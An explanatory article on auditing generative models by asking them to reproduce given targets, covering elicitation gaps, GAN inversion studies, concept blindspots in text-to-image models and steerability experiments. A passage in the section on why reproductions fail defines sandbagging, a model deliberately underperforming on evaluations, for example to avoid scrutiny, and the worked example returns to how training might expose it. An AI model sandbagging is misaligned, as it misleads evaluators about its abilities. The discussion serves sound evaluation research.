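# Auditing AI models by asking them to reproduce given targets

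## What a reproduction test asks of a model

In a reproduction audit, auditors ask an AI model to recreate a set of existing examples, called targets, and look for patterns in its failures. A target can be anything the model might be expected to produce, such as a photograph, a television script or an exam answer. Most of the models audited are generative, meaning they have learned from large collections of text or images and produce new text or images in response to an input, usually a written instruction called a prompt. Researchers use these audits to find out what a model leaves out, what it refuses to produce, and how much ability ordinary tests miss.

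A restaurant owner could use the same method to find gaps in a new cook's training. The owner picks forty dishes from other restaurants, describes each one to the cook, tastes the results against the originals and lists the ones that came out badly. If nearly every dish on the list involves pastry, the owner has found a gap. Letting the cook choose the menu for a month would have produced good dinners but hidden that gap, because a sensible cook avoids dishes that go wrong.

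### The five parts of an audit

Auditors first choose the targets, and this choice limits what they can find. Testing a cook on forty French dishes won't reveal that the cook doesn't know Sichuan food. Auditors also need to be able to say what the set of targets represents. Otherwise, knowing that the model failed on a third of them means little.

The auditors then write the brief, which is whatever they tell or show the model about the target: a name, a synopsis, or a description of several hundred words. If the brief has too little detail, the model has to guess, and if it has too much, it gives away the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the extreme case, a prompt that supplies a passage and asks for it back word for word. A capable model can do this with almost any passage, so success shows only that it can copy.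 A sufficiently detailed description raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

How auditors collect the attempts affects the result, because most generative models have some randomness built in and can produce a different output each time they get the same prompt. The auditors have to decide how many attempts to allow, whether to revise the brief between attempts, and whether to keep the best result or the average. The best of fifty attempts measures what the model can do, but a user should expect something closer to the average.

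A scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model, then judges how closely each attempt matches its target. This is easy for a multiple-choice answer and hard for a picture. In *Image Regeneration*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compare the task to a painter copying a painting. They argue that comparing two images is fairer than comparing an image with a sentence, because a sentence carries much less detail. In their own procedure, however, a language model first turns the reference picture into a written description, so the image generator loses marks for anything the description omits. The scorer also needs checking, and a simple control is to have it score the original. If it fails the original, its failing grades for the copies are unreliable.

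Finally, the auditors look for patterns, because a single failure could be a one-off. They sort the failures by some feature, such as subject, country or length, and compare the failure rate for targets with the feature against the rate for targets without it. Raw counts would mislead, because if most of the targets show people, most of the failures probably will too.

### Why a sample of outputs is not enough

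Asking a model to reproduce given targets can reveal omissions that an auditor could miss by looking through a large number of its outputs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives the basic reason, which is that samples show only what a generator can make. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an older type of image generator.) Someone could look through thousands of convincing street scenes without noticing that none of them contains a bicycle, because nothing in a picture marks where one should have been. An auditor who thinks to check for bicycles is using an outside idea of what streets contain, and a set of targets supplies that idea systematically.

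Rare outputs are also hard to distinguish from impossible ones by sampling. If one output in 10,000 contains a bicycle, a sample of 1,000 will contain no bicycles about 90% of the time. Asking the model to reproduce a target that contains a bicycle tests directly whether it can produce one. Sampling is still better for learning what a model produces by default.

### Why a reproduction fails

A cook who can make éclairs may still produce a flat one. Similarly, when a model fails to reproduce a target, inability is only one of several possible explanations.

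The model may be unable to produce anything close to the target, whatever input it gets. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) call everything a model can generate its producible set. They give a formula that separates the limits of that set from users' difficulty in reaching what is in it.

The model may instead have the general ability but lack knowledge of this particular target. An image generator might be able to draw any building from a good description but not know what one named town hall looks like. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model usually gets it right in at least one setting that resembles the original text, and as known only if the model usually gets it right under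 every phrasing tested. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case of the gap between storing and producing, in which a model fails to generate a correct answer in 1,000 attempts yet ranks that answer above every wrong candidate.

A refusal is an attempt that the model's training or a separate content filter blocks, whether or not the model could reproduce the target. Models also decline when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two reasons for declining as related but distinct. An audit should record "I can't help with that" separately from "I don't know that building".

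Sandbagging is harder to see, because the model does make an attempt, but a worse one than it could have made. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as performing below one's capabilities on an evaluation, and gives avoiding further scrutiny as a possible reason. A model need not plan to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that careless training could instil the behaviour by mistake, and that a dishonest developer could instil it on purpose.

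The auditors are responsible for the two remaining causes. First, the brief may have given too little detail, or a fault in the test software may have cut off part of it. Second, the scorer may have wrongly failed a good attempt.

A failure can have more than one of these causes. The model may refuse a target that it could not have produced anyway, and a model that no longer has to guess, because the brief is fuller, may still lack the ability to produce the target. The model can therefore still fail after one cause is fixed, even if that cause was real.

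Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists several techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several candidate answers and choosing the best. Further training also counts as elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded performance on a test and the best it could achieve with better elicitation. Auditors can't observe that best performance directly, only the best result so far, so any measured gap is a minimum. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is a claim about only one test configuration.

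### Three ways to attempt a reproduction

Prompting is the simplest method. Auditors give the model a written brief and collect its output, as any user would. This works even when the model's internals are secret. Because the test resembles ordinary use, its results bear directly on what people can get from the model, but every cause of failure listed above can also affect them.

Auditors with access to the model's internals can search directly for an input that produces the target, instead of describing the target in words. An image generator of the kind that Bau and colleagues studied turns a list of numbers into a picture. For a generator *G* and a target *x*, the search looks for the list of numbers *z* that minimises the distance between *G*(*z*) and *x*. It starts with a guess at *z*, measures the distance, adjusts *z* to reduce it, and repeats. If the model still fails to reproduce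 the target, neither vague instructions nor a content filter outside the model can be the cause.

The search can still fail by settling on an input where every small adjustment makes the picture worse, even though a much better input exists elsewhere. The natural control is to run the search on pictures the model generated, because a perfect input certainly exists for each of them. If the search cannot reproduce those pictures, its failure on a real photograph is very weak evidence that the model cannot produce that photograph.

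Success can also mislead, because a search over inputs with enough room can put the target into the input itself, as an overly detailed brief does. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) left a language model unchanged and adjusted only an input vector, a long list of numbers placed before the text, until the model reproduced a chosen passage. This worked even on strings of random words, which no model knows in advance, so much of the information must have been in the vector.

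The remaining way is to measure the probability that the model gives to the target. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The auditors can feed in the target and read off the probabilities without waiting for the model to write it. For a target made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₗ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

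$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If a target is 50 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of reproducing the whole target is about 0.005, or one in 194. A single attempt would almost certainly fail, even though the model is close at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes replacing the pass-or-fail result of one attempt with the number of attempts needed before the target is likely to appear. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which for this target passes one half at 135 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that nobody has to make these attempts,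 because a single pass of the target through the model is enough to compute the figure.

The calculation covers only one exact wording, so even a good paraphrase does not count. A low figure also applies only to the prompt and sampling method used. Cooper and colleagues state that failing to extract a passage is not evidence that the model was never trained on it, since the model may store the passage in a form that this procedure does not extract.

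### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, auditors choose 200 photographs of street markets and ask an image generator to recreate each one from a short brief. The scorer passes 120 attempts and fails 80, so the recorded success rate is 60%. The auditors then review the 80 failures.

| What happened to the target | Targets | Successes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at the first try | 120 | 120 |
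| Failed because the scorer misjudged a good attempt | 5 | 125 |
| Succeeded with a fuller brief | 21 | 146 |
| Succeeded after training on examples | 10 | 156 |
| Refused | 24 | 156 |
| Resisted everything tried | 20 | 156 |

The success rate is now 78%. Of the rise, 2.5 points come from correcting the scorer, not from better elicitation. The other 15.5 points are a minimum for the elicitation gap, if a fuller brief counts as elicitation and not as outside help. The model has not yet reproduced any of the 24 targets it refused or the 20 others that remain.

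The 5 misjudged attempts show that the model could make those pictures. They also cast doubt on the other 120, because a scorer that wrongly fails good attempts may also wrongly pass bad ones. If auditors recheck only the failures, the score can rise but not fall. The model might also have memorised some of the 120 from photographs in its training data, and recalling those would show little about its ability to draw markets.

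The 24 refusals show that something blocks these requests, which may be what the auditors wanted to know, but they don't show whether the model can reproduce those targets. Leaving them out gives 156 successes in 176 targets, or 89%, which is the success rate when the model answers. Counting them as failures gives 78%, which is the rate a user gets. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one can confuse readers.

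The 21 that needed a fuller brief show that the model can make the picture with the right instructions, but not whether it had already learned what the short brief left out. If the short brief named a local fruit and the longer one described its shape and colour, the model may have learned what the fruit looks like but failed to produce it from the name alone. Or the fruit may have been missing from its training data, and the model simply followed the description. To distinguish these cases, the auditors could add only details unrelated to the fruit, such as the camera angle or the light, to the short brief and check whether the model then produces the picture.

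The 10 that succeeded after training are the hardest to interpret. The training may have released an ability the model already had, as one would expect from sandbagging, or the model may have learned something new from the examples. Taylor and colleagues separate elicitation from detection because the same training can raise the scores of models that were never holding back, so a jump in performance does not by itself show that a model was sandbagging. It helps to know how much training was needed, since a handful of examples is hardly enough to teach a complicated skill from nothing, whereas thousands might be.

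No method the auditors tried got the model to reproduce the remaining 20 targets. These are the best candidates for a real lack of ability, especially if they have something in common. If 15 of them show handwritten price signs, and only 18 of all 200 photographs do, the auditors have a specific weakness to investigate. But a better method might still work on some of the 20. The 10 targets that the model reproduced only after training would have been in this group if the auditors had stopped at better briefs.

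## Real photographs that image generators could not rebuild

Reproduction audits of image generators largely begin with the 2019 study by Bau and colleagues. Other researchers had already run a generator of written characters backwards to find pen strokes it could not draw. A photograph of a scene is a harder target because it contains many objects, and a generator can leave one out without spoiling the picture.

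The study audited generative adversarial networks, each of which is a pair of neural networks trained on the same collection of real pictures. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer easily do so.

These generators take no written instructions and have no content filter, so a missing object suggests that the generator cannot produce it, that the search failed to find the right input, or that the scoring was wrong.

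### Comparing the contents of real and generated scenes

Bau and colleagues took their photographs from LSUN, a large public collection of scene images. They audited three generators trained on bedrooms (WGAN-GP, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN) and a Progressive GAN trained on church exteriors. A supplement adds kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms.

"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" compared 10,000 pictures from each generator with 10,000 real photographs. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes, measured how much of each picture was bed, curtain, lamp and so on. If curtains take up much less of the average generated bedroom than of the average real one, the generator draws too few curtains or draws them too small.

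To combine the differences across all classes into one number, the study defines a Fréchet segmentation distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

*μ* lists the average area of each object class, and *Σ* records how those areas vary and which objects tend to appear together. The subscript *g* stands for the generated pictures and *t* for the training photographs. The first term grows when the generator draws too much or too little of an object class. The second grows when objects vary or combine differently than they do in real scenes.

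Two samples of real photographs also differ slightly by chance, so as a control, the researchers measured the distance between two random samples of 10,000 real bedroom photographs.

| Pictures compared with real bedrooms | Distance | Examples of what was underrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
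| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 | (control) |

Even the best generator's images were about four times as far from the real photographs as the real photographs were from each other. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. In the supplement, the generated kitchens had too few chairs and stove exhausts, and the generated living rooms had too few coffee tables and ottomans.

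Rarity does not fully explain which objects the generator left out. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, but the generator left out people rather than fountains, and the study does not establish why.

The comparison also depends on the segmentation network. If a generator drew people as unrecognisable smears, the network might find no people, and the score would be the same as if the generator had drawn none. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at how the generator reproduces a particular photograph that contains a person.

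### Working backwards through the layers

Searching directly for the random numbers that produce a given picture had worked on small generators with 5 layers, but on the 15-layer Progressive GAN it failed even for pictures the generator itself had made.

Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by splitting the generator in two. The early layers turn the random numbers into a much larger set of intermediate values, and the later layers turn those values into a picture. The researchers searched for the intermediate values instead of the random numbers. The later layers produce every picture the generator can make, so if no intermediate values produce a given picture, no random numbers will either.

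To start the search, the researchers trained another network, one layer at a time, to run the generator backwards and estimate which random numbers lay behind a picture. They fed that estimate through the generator's early layers, then adjusted the values at each of those layers to bring the result closer to the photograph. They measured closeness by comparing pixels and features extracted by an image-recognition network. A penalty on large adjustments kept the values near those that the early layers might plausibly produce.

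Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared completely from the reconstructed church photographs. The generator drew the scene as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly, which rules out the smear explanation for these pictures. Bau and colleagues report a similar effect for vehicles on their project page.

The generator sometimes drew something else in place of the missing object. When the researchers gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the reconstruction looked like a bed with a white sheet. A bedroom generator doesn't need to be able to draw dining tables, so this substitution isn't a fault in the way the missing people are, but it shows that a gap in what a generator can draw can lead to a convincing picture of the wrong thing. The church generator kept the overall shape of some buildings but lost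 their architectural style, and it made indoor photographs look like outdoor scenes.

### Did the generator fail, or the search?

The main objection to this method is that a poor reconstruction may be caused by the search rather than the generator. Bau and colleagues tested for this by running their search on 100 pictures the generator had made. The search reproduced them with more than 99% accuracy, which the older methods they tried did not reach. They concluded that large differences between a photograph and its reconstruction were unlikely to be caused by the search.

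This control is good but incomplete, because the 100 pictures came from ordinary random inputs, the same kind the backwards network was trained on. A photograph of a crowd might need a very unusual input, and the penalty on large adjustments could stop the search from reaching it. The control is therefore strong evidence that the generator hardly ever produces such a picture, but somewhat weaker evidence that it can't.

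Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019), in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, challenged the usual inference that a generator cannot make a picture if a search fails to find it. They used BigGAN, a larger generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. They too began with pictures the generator had made. Searches that compared only pixels often got stuck. When the researchers also compared features from an image-recognition network, leaving the generator unchanged, the search recovered 1,000 generated pictures with insignificant error.

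With real photographs, a search over the ordinary input *z* gave pictures that were related to the target but clearly different. Pividori and colleagues then allowed the search to change the output of the generator's first layer as well. That output typically contains ten to a hundred times as many numbers as *z*, but in normal use *z* determines all of them, so most combinations never occur. Writing *G*₁ for the first layer and *G*₂ for the rest, they looked for a picture of the form

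$$G_2\big(G_1(z) + \delta\big)$$

where *δ* is a shift that no ordinary input would cause. They first found the best *z*, then the *δ* that brought the picture closest to the photograph, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few of the numbers. This rebuilt the real photographs with high visual fidelity.

With this much freedom, the search might have stored the photograph in the values it adjusted. Pividori and colleagues found that without the penalty, the search matched the target, but small changes to the solution degraded the picture. With the penalty, moving gradually away from the reconstruction produced a series of new, plausible pictures. This is reasonable evidence that the later layers had learned something about such scenes and were not just copying the target.

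This result weakens one interpretation of the 2019 omissions, that a generator has learned nothing about whatever it fails to draw. The later layers may be able to draw things that ordinary inputs never lead them to produce. The omissions still occur in normal use, where someone can only supply *z*. Bau and colleagues had also allowed adjustments inside the network, and the people still disappeared. Pividori and colleagues used a different generator and different photographs, so they did not retest the missing people and fences. The result doesn't affect the comparison of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes, because that comparison involves no search.

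### Searching for 32,000 concepts

An audit that uses a list of 336 object classes can find only omissions that are on the list. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the categories instead. They also moved from GANs to text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt.

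Bohacek and colleagues start with DINOv2, a vision network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. Each number reflects a mixture of many features, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent such a list using a few entries from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original list from those entries. Because only a few entries can be active for each picture, each entry tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a palm tree or a shadow under an animal. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries, which they call concepts.

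The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, and gave the captions to four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four had been trained on LAION-5B, so the targets resembled their training data. The autoencoder measured how strongly each concept was active in the original pictures and in the generated ones.

For concept *k*, the measure is

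$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\bar{a}_k^{\,\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_k^{\,\text{real}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where each *ā* is the concept's average activation in one set of pictures. The function *σ*, called the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if the value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

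Suppose a concept has an average activation of 3.1 in the real pictures and 0.6 in the generated ones (these numbers are invented). The difference is −2.5. Since *e*^2.5 is about 12.2, the measure is 1/(1 + 12.2), or about 0.076, and the concept counts as suppressed. If the two averages were swapped, the measure would be about 0.924, and the concept would count as exaggerated.

The cut-offs correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in either direction. Activations are never negative, so a concept that averages less than 2.2 in the real pictures can't count as suppressed, even if it vanishes from the generated ones. For example, a concept that fell from 1.0 to zero would score 0.27. The test can therefore miss real omissions, especially of rare content, because its average is already low in the real pictures.

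The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents. The exaggerated ones included wooden background textures, palm trees and the shadows under animals, which the models drew as nearly solid black. In all four models, extreme suppression was more common than extreme exaggeration. Concepts that were rare in the real photographs tended to show larger discrepancies than common ones.

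Some gaps appeared in only one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew correctly. Across all 32,000 concepts, the values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models were trained on LAION-5B, so the training pictures probably don't fully explain the gaps.

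A model may fail to rebuild a photograph because the written caption is poor, a possible cause that the GAN studies had avoided. Web captions are often vague, and a model can't be expected to draw a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention. When Bohacek and colleagues looked at individual pictures with large discrepancies, they traced some of the discrepancies to poor captions, but in other cases the caption clearly described the missing content. The best example is the blank areas of documents, where the caption specified solid white and none of the four models drew it.

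The scorer could also be at fault. A concept detector may respond less strongly to a generated bird feeder than to a photographed one because the two pictures differ in style. This risk remains with better models. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) compares real scientific images with ones from Google's Nano Banana Pro and finds that a vision network places them in separate clusters even when their content matches. The generated images have too much fine, high-contrast detail, which makes them look artificially sharp.

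A good match can also be misleading. Some of the generated pictures with the smallest discrepancies were close to their targets because the models had repeated common templates memorised from the training data, such as the outline of a piece of clothing.

The test by Bohacek and colleagues records what a model draws from one particular caption, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that some of the missing concepts lie outside the models' abilities. Another prompt might produce those concepts, or researchers might produce them by steering the model's internal values directly. The results are better evidence of what these models tend to leave out. They apply only to content that is reasonably common in the sample of 10,000 pictures, so culturally specific objects need their own target sets.

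### Newer generators

The four models are old; Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) cover a longer period, with thirteen openly available models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image, released in August 2025. They took 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 200 classes and had each model generate a matching set, prompting it with either the class name alone or a caption that a language model had written for each photograph.

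One of their measures, coverage, is close to a reproduction score. It is the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture nearby, with nearness measured by a vision network. They also trained an image classifier on each generated set and tested it on real photographs. If the generated goldfish include only some of the ways goldfish look in real photographs, the classifier will fail on the rest. The table gives results for pictures generated from class names.

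| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | (same test) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (February 2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (August 2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (August 2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer models follow prompts better and produce more attractive pictures, but they covered less of the variety in real photographs. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised almost all of that model's other pictures and very few real ones. Much of this was due to the prompts. Detailed captions increased coverage considerably, especially for the models that had done badly with class names, but fine texture improved much less and remained poor.

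Adamkiewicz and colleagues traced part of the texture problem to the decoder, which many of these models use to expand a compressed version of the picture into the final image. The researchers compressed and expanded the real photographs, with no generation in between, and trained classifiers on the results. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.0% to about 70%. When they filtered the pictures to keep only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%. As with the later layers of a GAN, every generated picture passes through the decoder, so no prompt can bring back detail that the decoder can't produce. The same objection applies too, since the detail may have been lost in the compression step, which might not have produced the best compressed version.

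A model that keeps producing similar pictures may still be able to produce varied ones. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that two text-to-image models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, produced very similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. These models gradually turn random noise into a picture. When the researchers adjusted the starting noise to make the results differ from one another, they got much more variety without losing quality. They did not retrain the models, so the varied pictures were already in the producible set.

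If something is missing from a small sample of generated pictures, the model may still be able to produce it. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a tool that compares a set of generated pictures with a list of possible variations on the prompt and flags any that are absent. For "A photo of a doctor", Flux.1 schnell produced no women, while each of the three other models produced at least one. Flux.1 schnell might still draw a female doctor if asked for one.

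Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested four more recent commercial models in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. They started with about 7,000 photographs, each with a description written by a person, and used a language model to pick the 48 hardest descriptions. Each image generator made one attempt per description. One language model then wrote a checklist for every picture, and another used it to mark the generated image while also seeing the original photograph. Gemini 3 Pro Image (the official name of Nano Banana Pro) averaged 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3.

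The two leading models lost points mainly for drawing the wrong number of objects and distorting shapes. The other two garbled text more often, and Ideogram 3.0 in particular left out requested elements. The 2019 GANs typically failed by leaving things out entirely, but this was not the main problem for the best models, even on descriptions chosen for their difficulty.

One target, a photograph of a mailbox shaped like a car with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD." on its sign, shows how much a result can depend on the scorer. FLUX.2 earned 44 of the 54 available points, losing 10 because its mailbox did not look like a car. The scorer then deducted 6 points for broken geometry, 5 for things that didn't belong and 6 for garbled characters in the address, which left 27 points, or 50%. But the same scorer had already given FLUX.2 10 points for writing the address exactly right, and Abdoli and colleagues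 state that all four models did so. Without the deduction for garbled characters, the result would be 61%.

A difference of that size on one picture has little effect on an average over 48, but the top two models are only 2.5 points apart. The scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also comes from the same company as the winning model. It scored 192 generated pictures but not the original photographs, which would have served as a control.

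*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which one model looks at a target picture and instructs an image generator, then sends corrections over several rounds. The researchers paired each of two describing models with each of two generators. The choice of describer affected the quality of the reconstructions more than the choice of generator did, but the generator determined whether the corrections improved the image or made it worse. Mathematical and geometric pictures were the hardest to rebuild.

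*PROVE* (2026) searches for the prompt that best recovers a given picture, much as the GAN studies searched for random numbers. It uses FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as the generators. The targets include real photographs and pictures that the generators made from known prompts.

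## Asking people to recreate a model's own outputs

Vafa and colleagues took their targets from the image generator under test. They gave the model a prompt, kept the picture it made, and showed the picture but not the prompt to a person, who then tried to get the same model to produce it again. Because the model had already made the picture, a failed attempt could not mean that the model was unable to produce it, as it might if the target were a photograph.

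Bau and colleagues had also used a generator's own pictures as targets, but only to check that their search worked. Vafa and colleagues made reproducing a model's own outputs their main test, and had people write prompts instead of running a search. They measure what they call steerability, which is how well a user with a particular goal can get a model to produce something that meets it.

### Separating what a model can make from what users get

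Suppose a function *r* scores every possible output by how well it meets a user's goal. Let *X* be the set of all possible outputs, *S*ₘ the producible set of model *m*, and *h* the output the user ends up with. The user's total shortfall is the best possible score minus the score of *h*. Subtracting the best score within the producible set, and then adding it back, splits this shortfall into two parts:

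$$\underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - \max_{x \in S_m} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S_m} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The producibility gap is what the user loses because the model can't make anything better. The steerability gap is what the user loses by not getting the best output the model can make. Neither gap can be negative, because the producible set is part of *X* and contains the user's output. Researchers rate a model by averaging the gaps over many goals.

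The table shows how this works with invented scores out of 10.

| Case | Best possible | Best the model can make | What the user gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, user's own goal | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model B, user's own goal | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B, target taken from model B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

When users pursue their own goals, they get a score of 5 with either model. Model A needs to get better at making pictures, while model B can already make better ones but users need a better way to ask for them. A test that records only the final score would not show this difference.

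The highest score a model's outputs can reach is hard to find in practice, because finding it would mean searching through every prompt. Using a target sampled from the model makes this search unnecessary. If *t* is the target and *r* measures similarity to *t*, nothing can score higher than *t* itself. Since *t* is also in the producible set, both maximums in the producibility gap equal *r*(*t*), so that gap is zero and any remaining shortfall is the steerability gap.

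This choice of target also helps rule out some other causes of failure. At least one written prompt can produce the picture, and that prompt got past any content filter, so a refusal would have to come from the participant's wording.

### Five attempts at a picture

Vafa and colleagues tested ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, two versions of Flux and four of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They made the targets with prompts from PixelProse, a large collection of detailed image captions. Each of the 277 participants worked on two of the 554 targets and had five attempts at each. After each attempt they could see the result and change their prompt.

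Other people then rated the results. For the similarity ratings, the researchers included pairs of the target next to an exact copy of itself, as examples of a 10. This resembles the control of scoring the original, but its purpose was to teach raters the scale.

Raters judged about 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They preferred the fifth attempt to the first only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Photon-flash got the highest similarity ratings and DALL-E 2 the lowest. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

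Eight of the ten models averaged between 0.65 and 0.70 on DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. DALL-E 3 scored 0.62 and DALL-E 2 scored 0.52. These scores are hard to compare because the targets for each model were its own pictures, and intricate pictures are harder to recreate than plain ones.

A model that could make only one picture would have no steerability gap on this test. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this by limiting the random seeds available to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. A random seed is a number that fixes the random part of generation, so the same prompt and seed give the same picture. With fewer seeds, participants got closer to their targets, but the model became worse at matching pictures from other generators. An audit that reports a steerability score should therefore also report a producibility score.

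The researchers could only approximate that second score. They took 50 pictures from other generators for each version of the model, had a language model vary the original prompts, and kept the closest picture from up to 30 combinations of prompt and seed, so they might have missed a much better match.

### How much of the improvement was luck

Participants' best attempts scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first attempts. This does not by itself show that they were learning to use the models, because the best of several attempts tends to beat the first even if nobody learns anything. If five attempts differ only by luck, the fifth will beat the first half the time, but the best of the five will beat the first 80% of the time.

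To estimate the effect of luck, Vafa and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite prompts without seeing the target or the first result. They sampled 100 sets of attempts and gave GPT-4o only the participant's first prompt from each. It wrote several variations of the prompt, the image generator made a picture from each, and the researchers kept the picture closest to the target. If none was closer than the participant's first attempt, they recorded an improvement of zero.

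The blind method achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when it made as many rewrites as they did, and 87% when it made 20. Most of their apparent skill could therefore come from making more attempts and keeping the best.

These two figures are close to what we would expect from luck alone. If scores follow a bell curve and all attempts are equally good on average, the best of 5 will beat the first by about 1.16 standard deviations and the best of 21 by about 1.89. The second improvement is 1.62 times the first, close to the measured ratio of 1.67 (87 to 52).

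The control isn't a perfect measure of luck because the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and extra detail may help in general, even when the writer has to guess it. Reporting the average result of the blind rewrites as well as the best, or rerunning the first prompt several times unchanged, would help separate the effect of detail from the effect of repeated tries.

Participants' average DreamSim score across eight of the models rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. These averages aren't based on picking the best result, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. Participants may have learned how the model responded to their words, or they may just have looked at the target again and added something they had left out.

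### Seeds, skill and realistic goals

Each attempt normally used a new random seed, so even a participant who guessed the original prompt word for word would have got a different picture. Better wording alone therefore could not have eliminated the steerability gap.

Vafa and colleagues ran another survey in which participants could choose their seeds, using the eight models that allow it. The average score was 0.674, compared with 0.672 without the choice, which was not a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that seeds are unimportant, because participants were unlikely to find the right one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for example, has more than four billion seeds, so a participant had almost no chance of finding the one that produced the target. The experiment with restricted seeds is more informative, because in its strictest version every attempt used the target's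 seed, and participants did better.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants a lighthouse at dusk won't mind if the clouds are in a different place. A scorer that compares the whole picture with the target will still give a lower score because of the clouds, so some of the measured gap may be due to strict scoring.

Participants' skill is another possible explanation. Vafa and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and professional illustrators or experienced users might have done better. But the researchers have some evidence that poor descriptions were not the whole problem. Raters judged whether each participant's first prompt better described the target or the picture the model had made from that prompt. In 54% of cases, it better described the target. If the model followed prompts closely, the prompt would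 usually describe the model's picture better, since that picture was made from it and the target was made from a different prompt.

A larger experiment also found that revising prompts is unreliable. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) describes an online game in which 2,250 players tried to recreate 191 images and saw a similarity score after each attempt. A change to the prompt improved the score only 40% to 60% of the time. Some of the targets were natural images, which the generator may not have been able to make. Vafa and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling their targets from the model itself.

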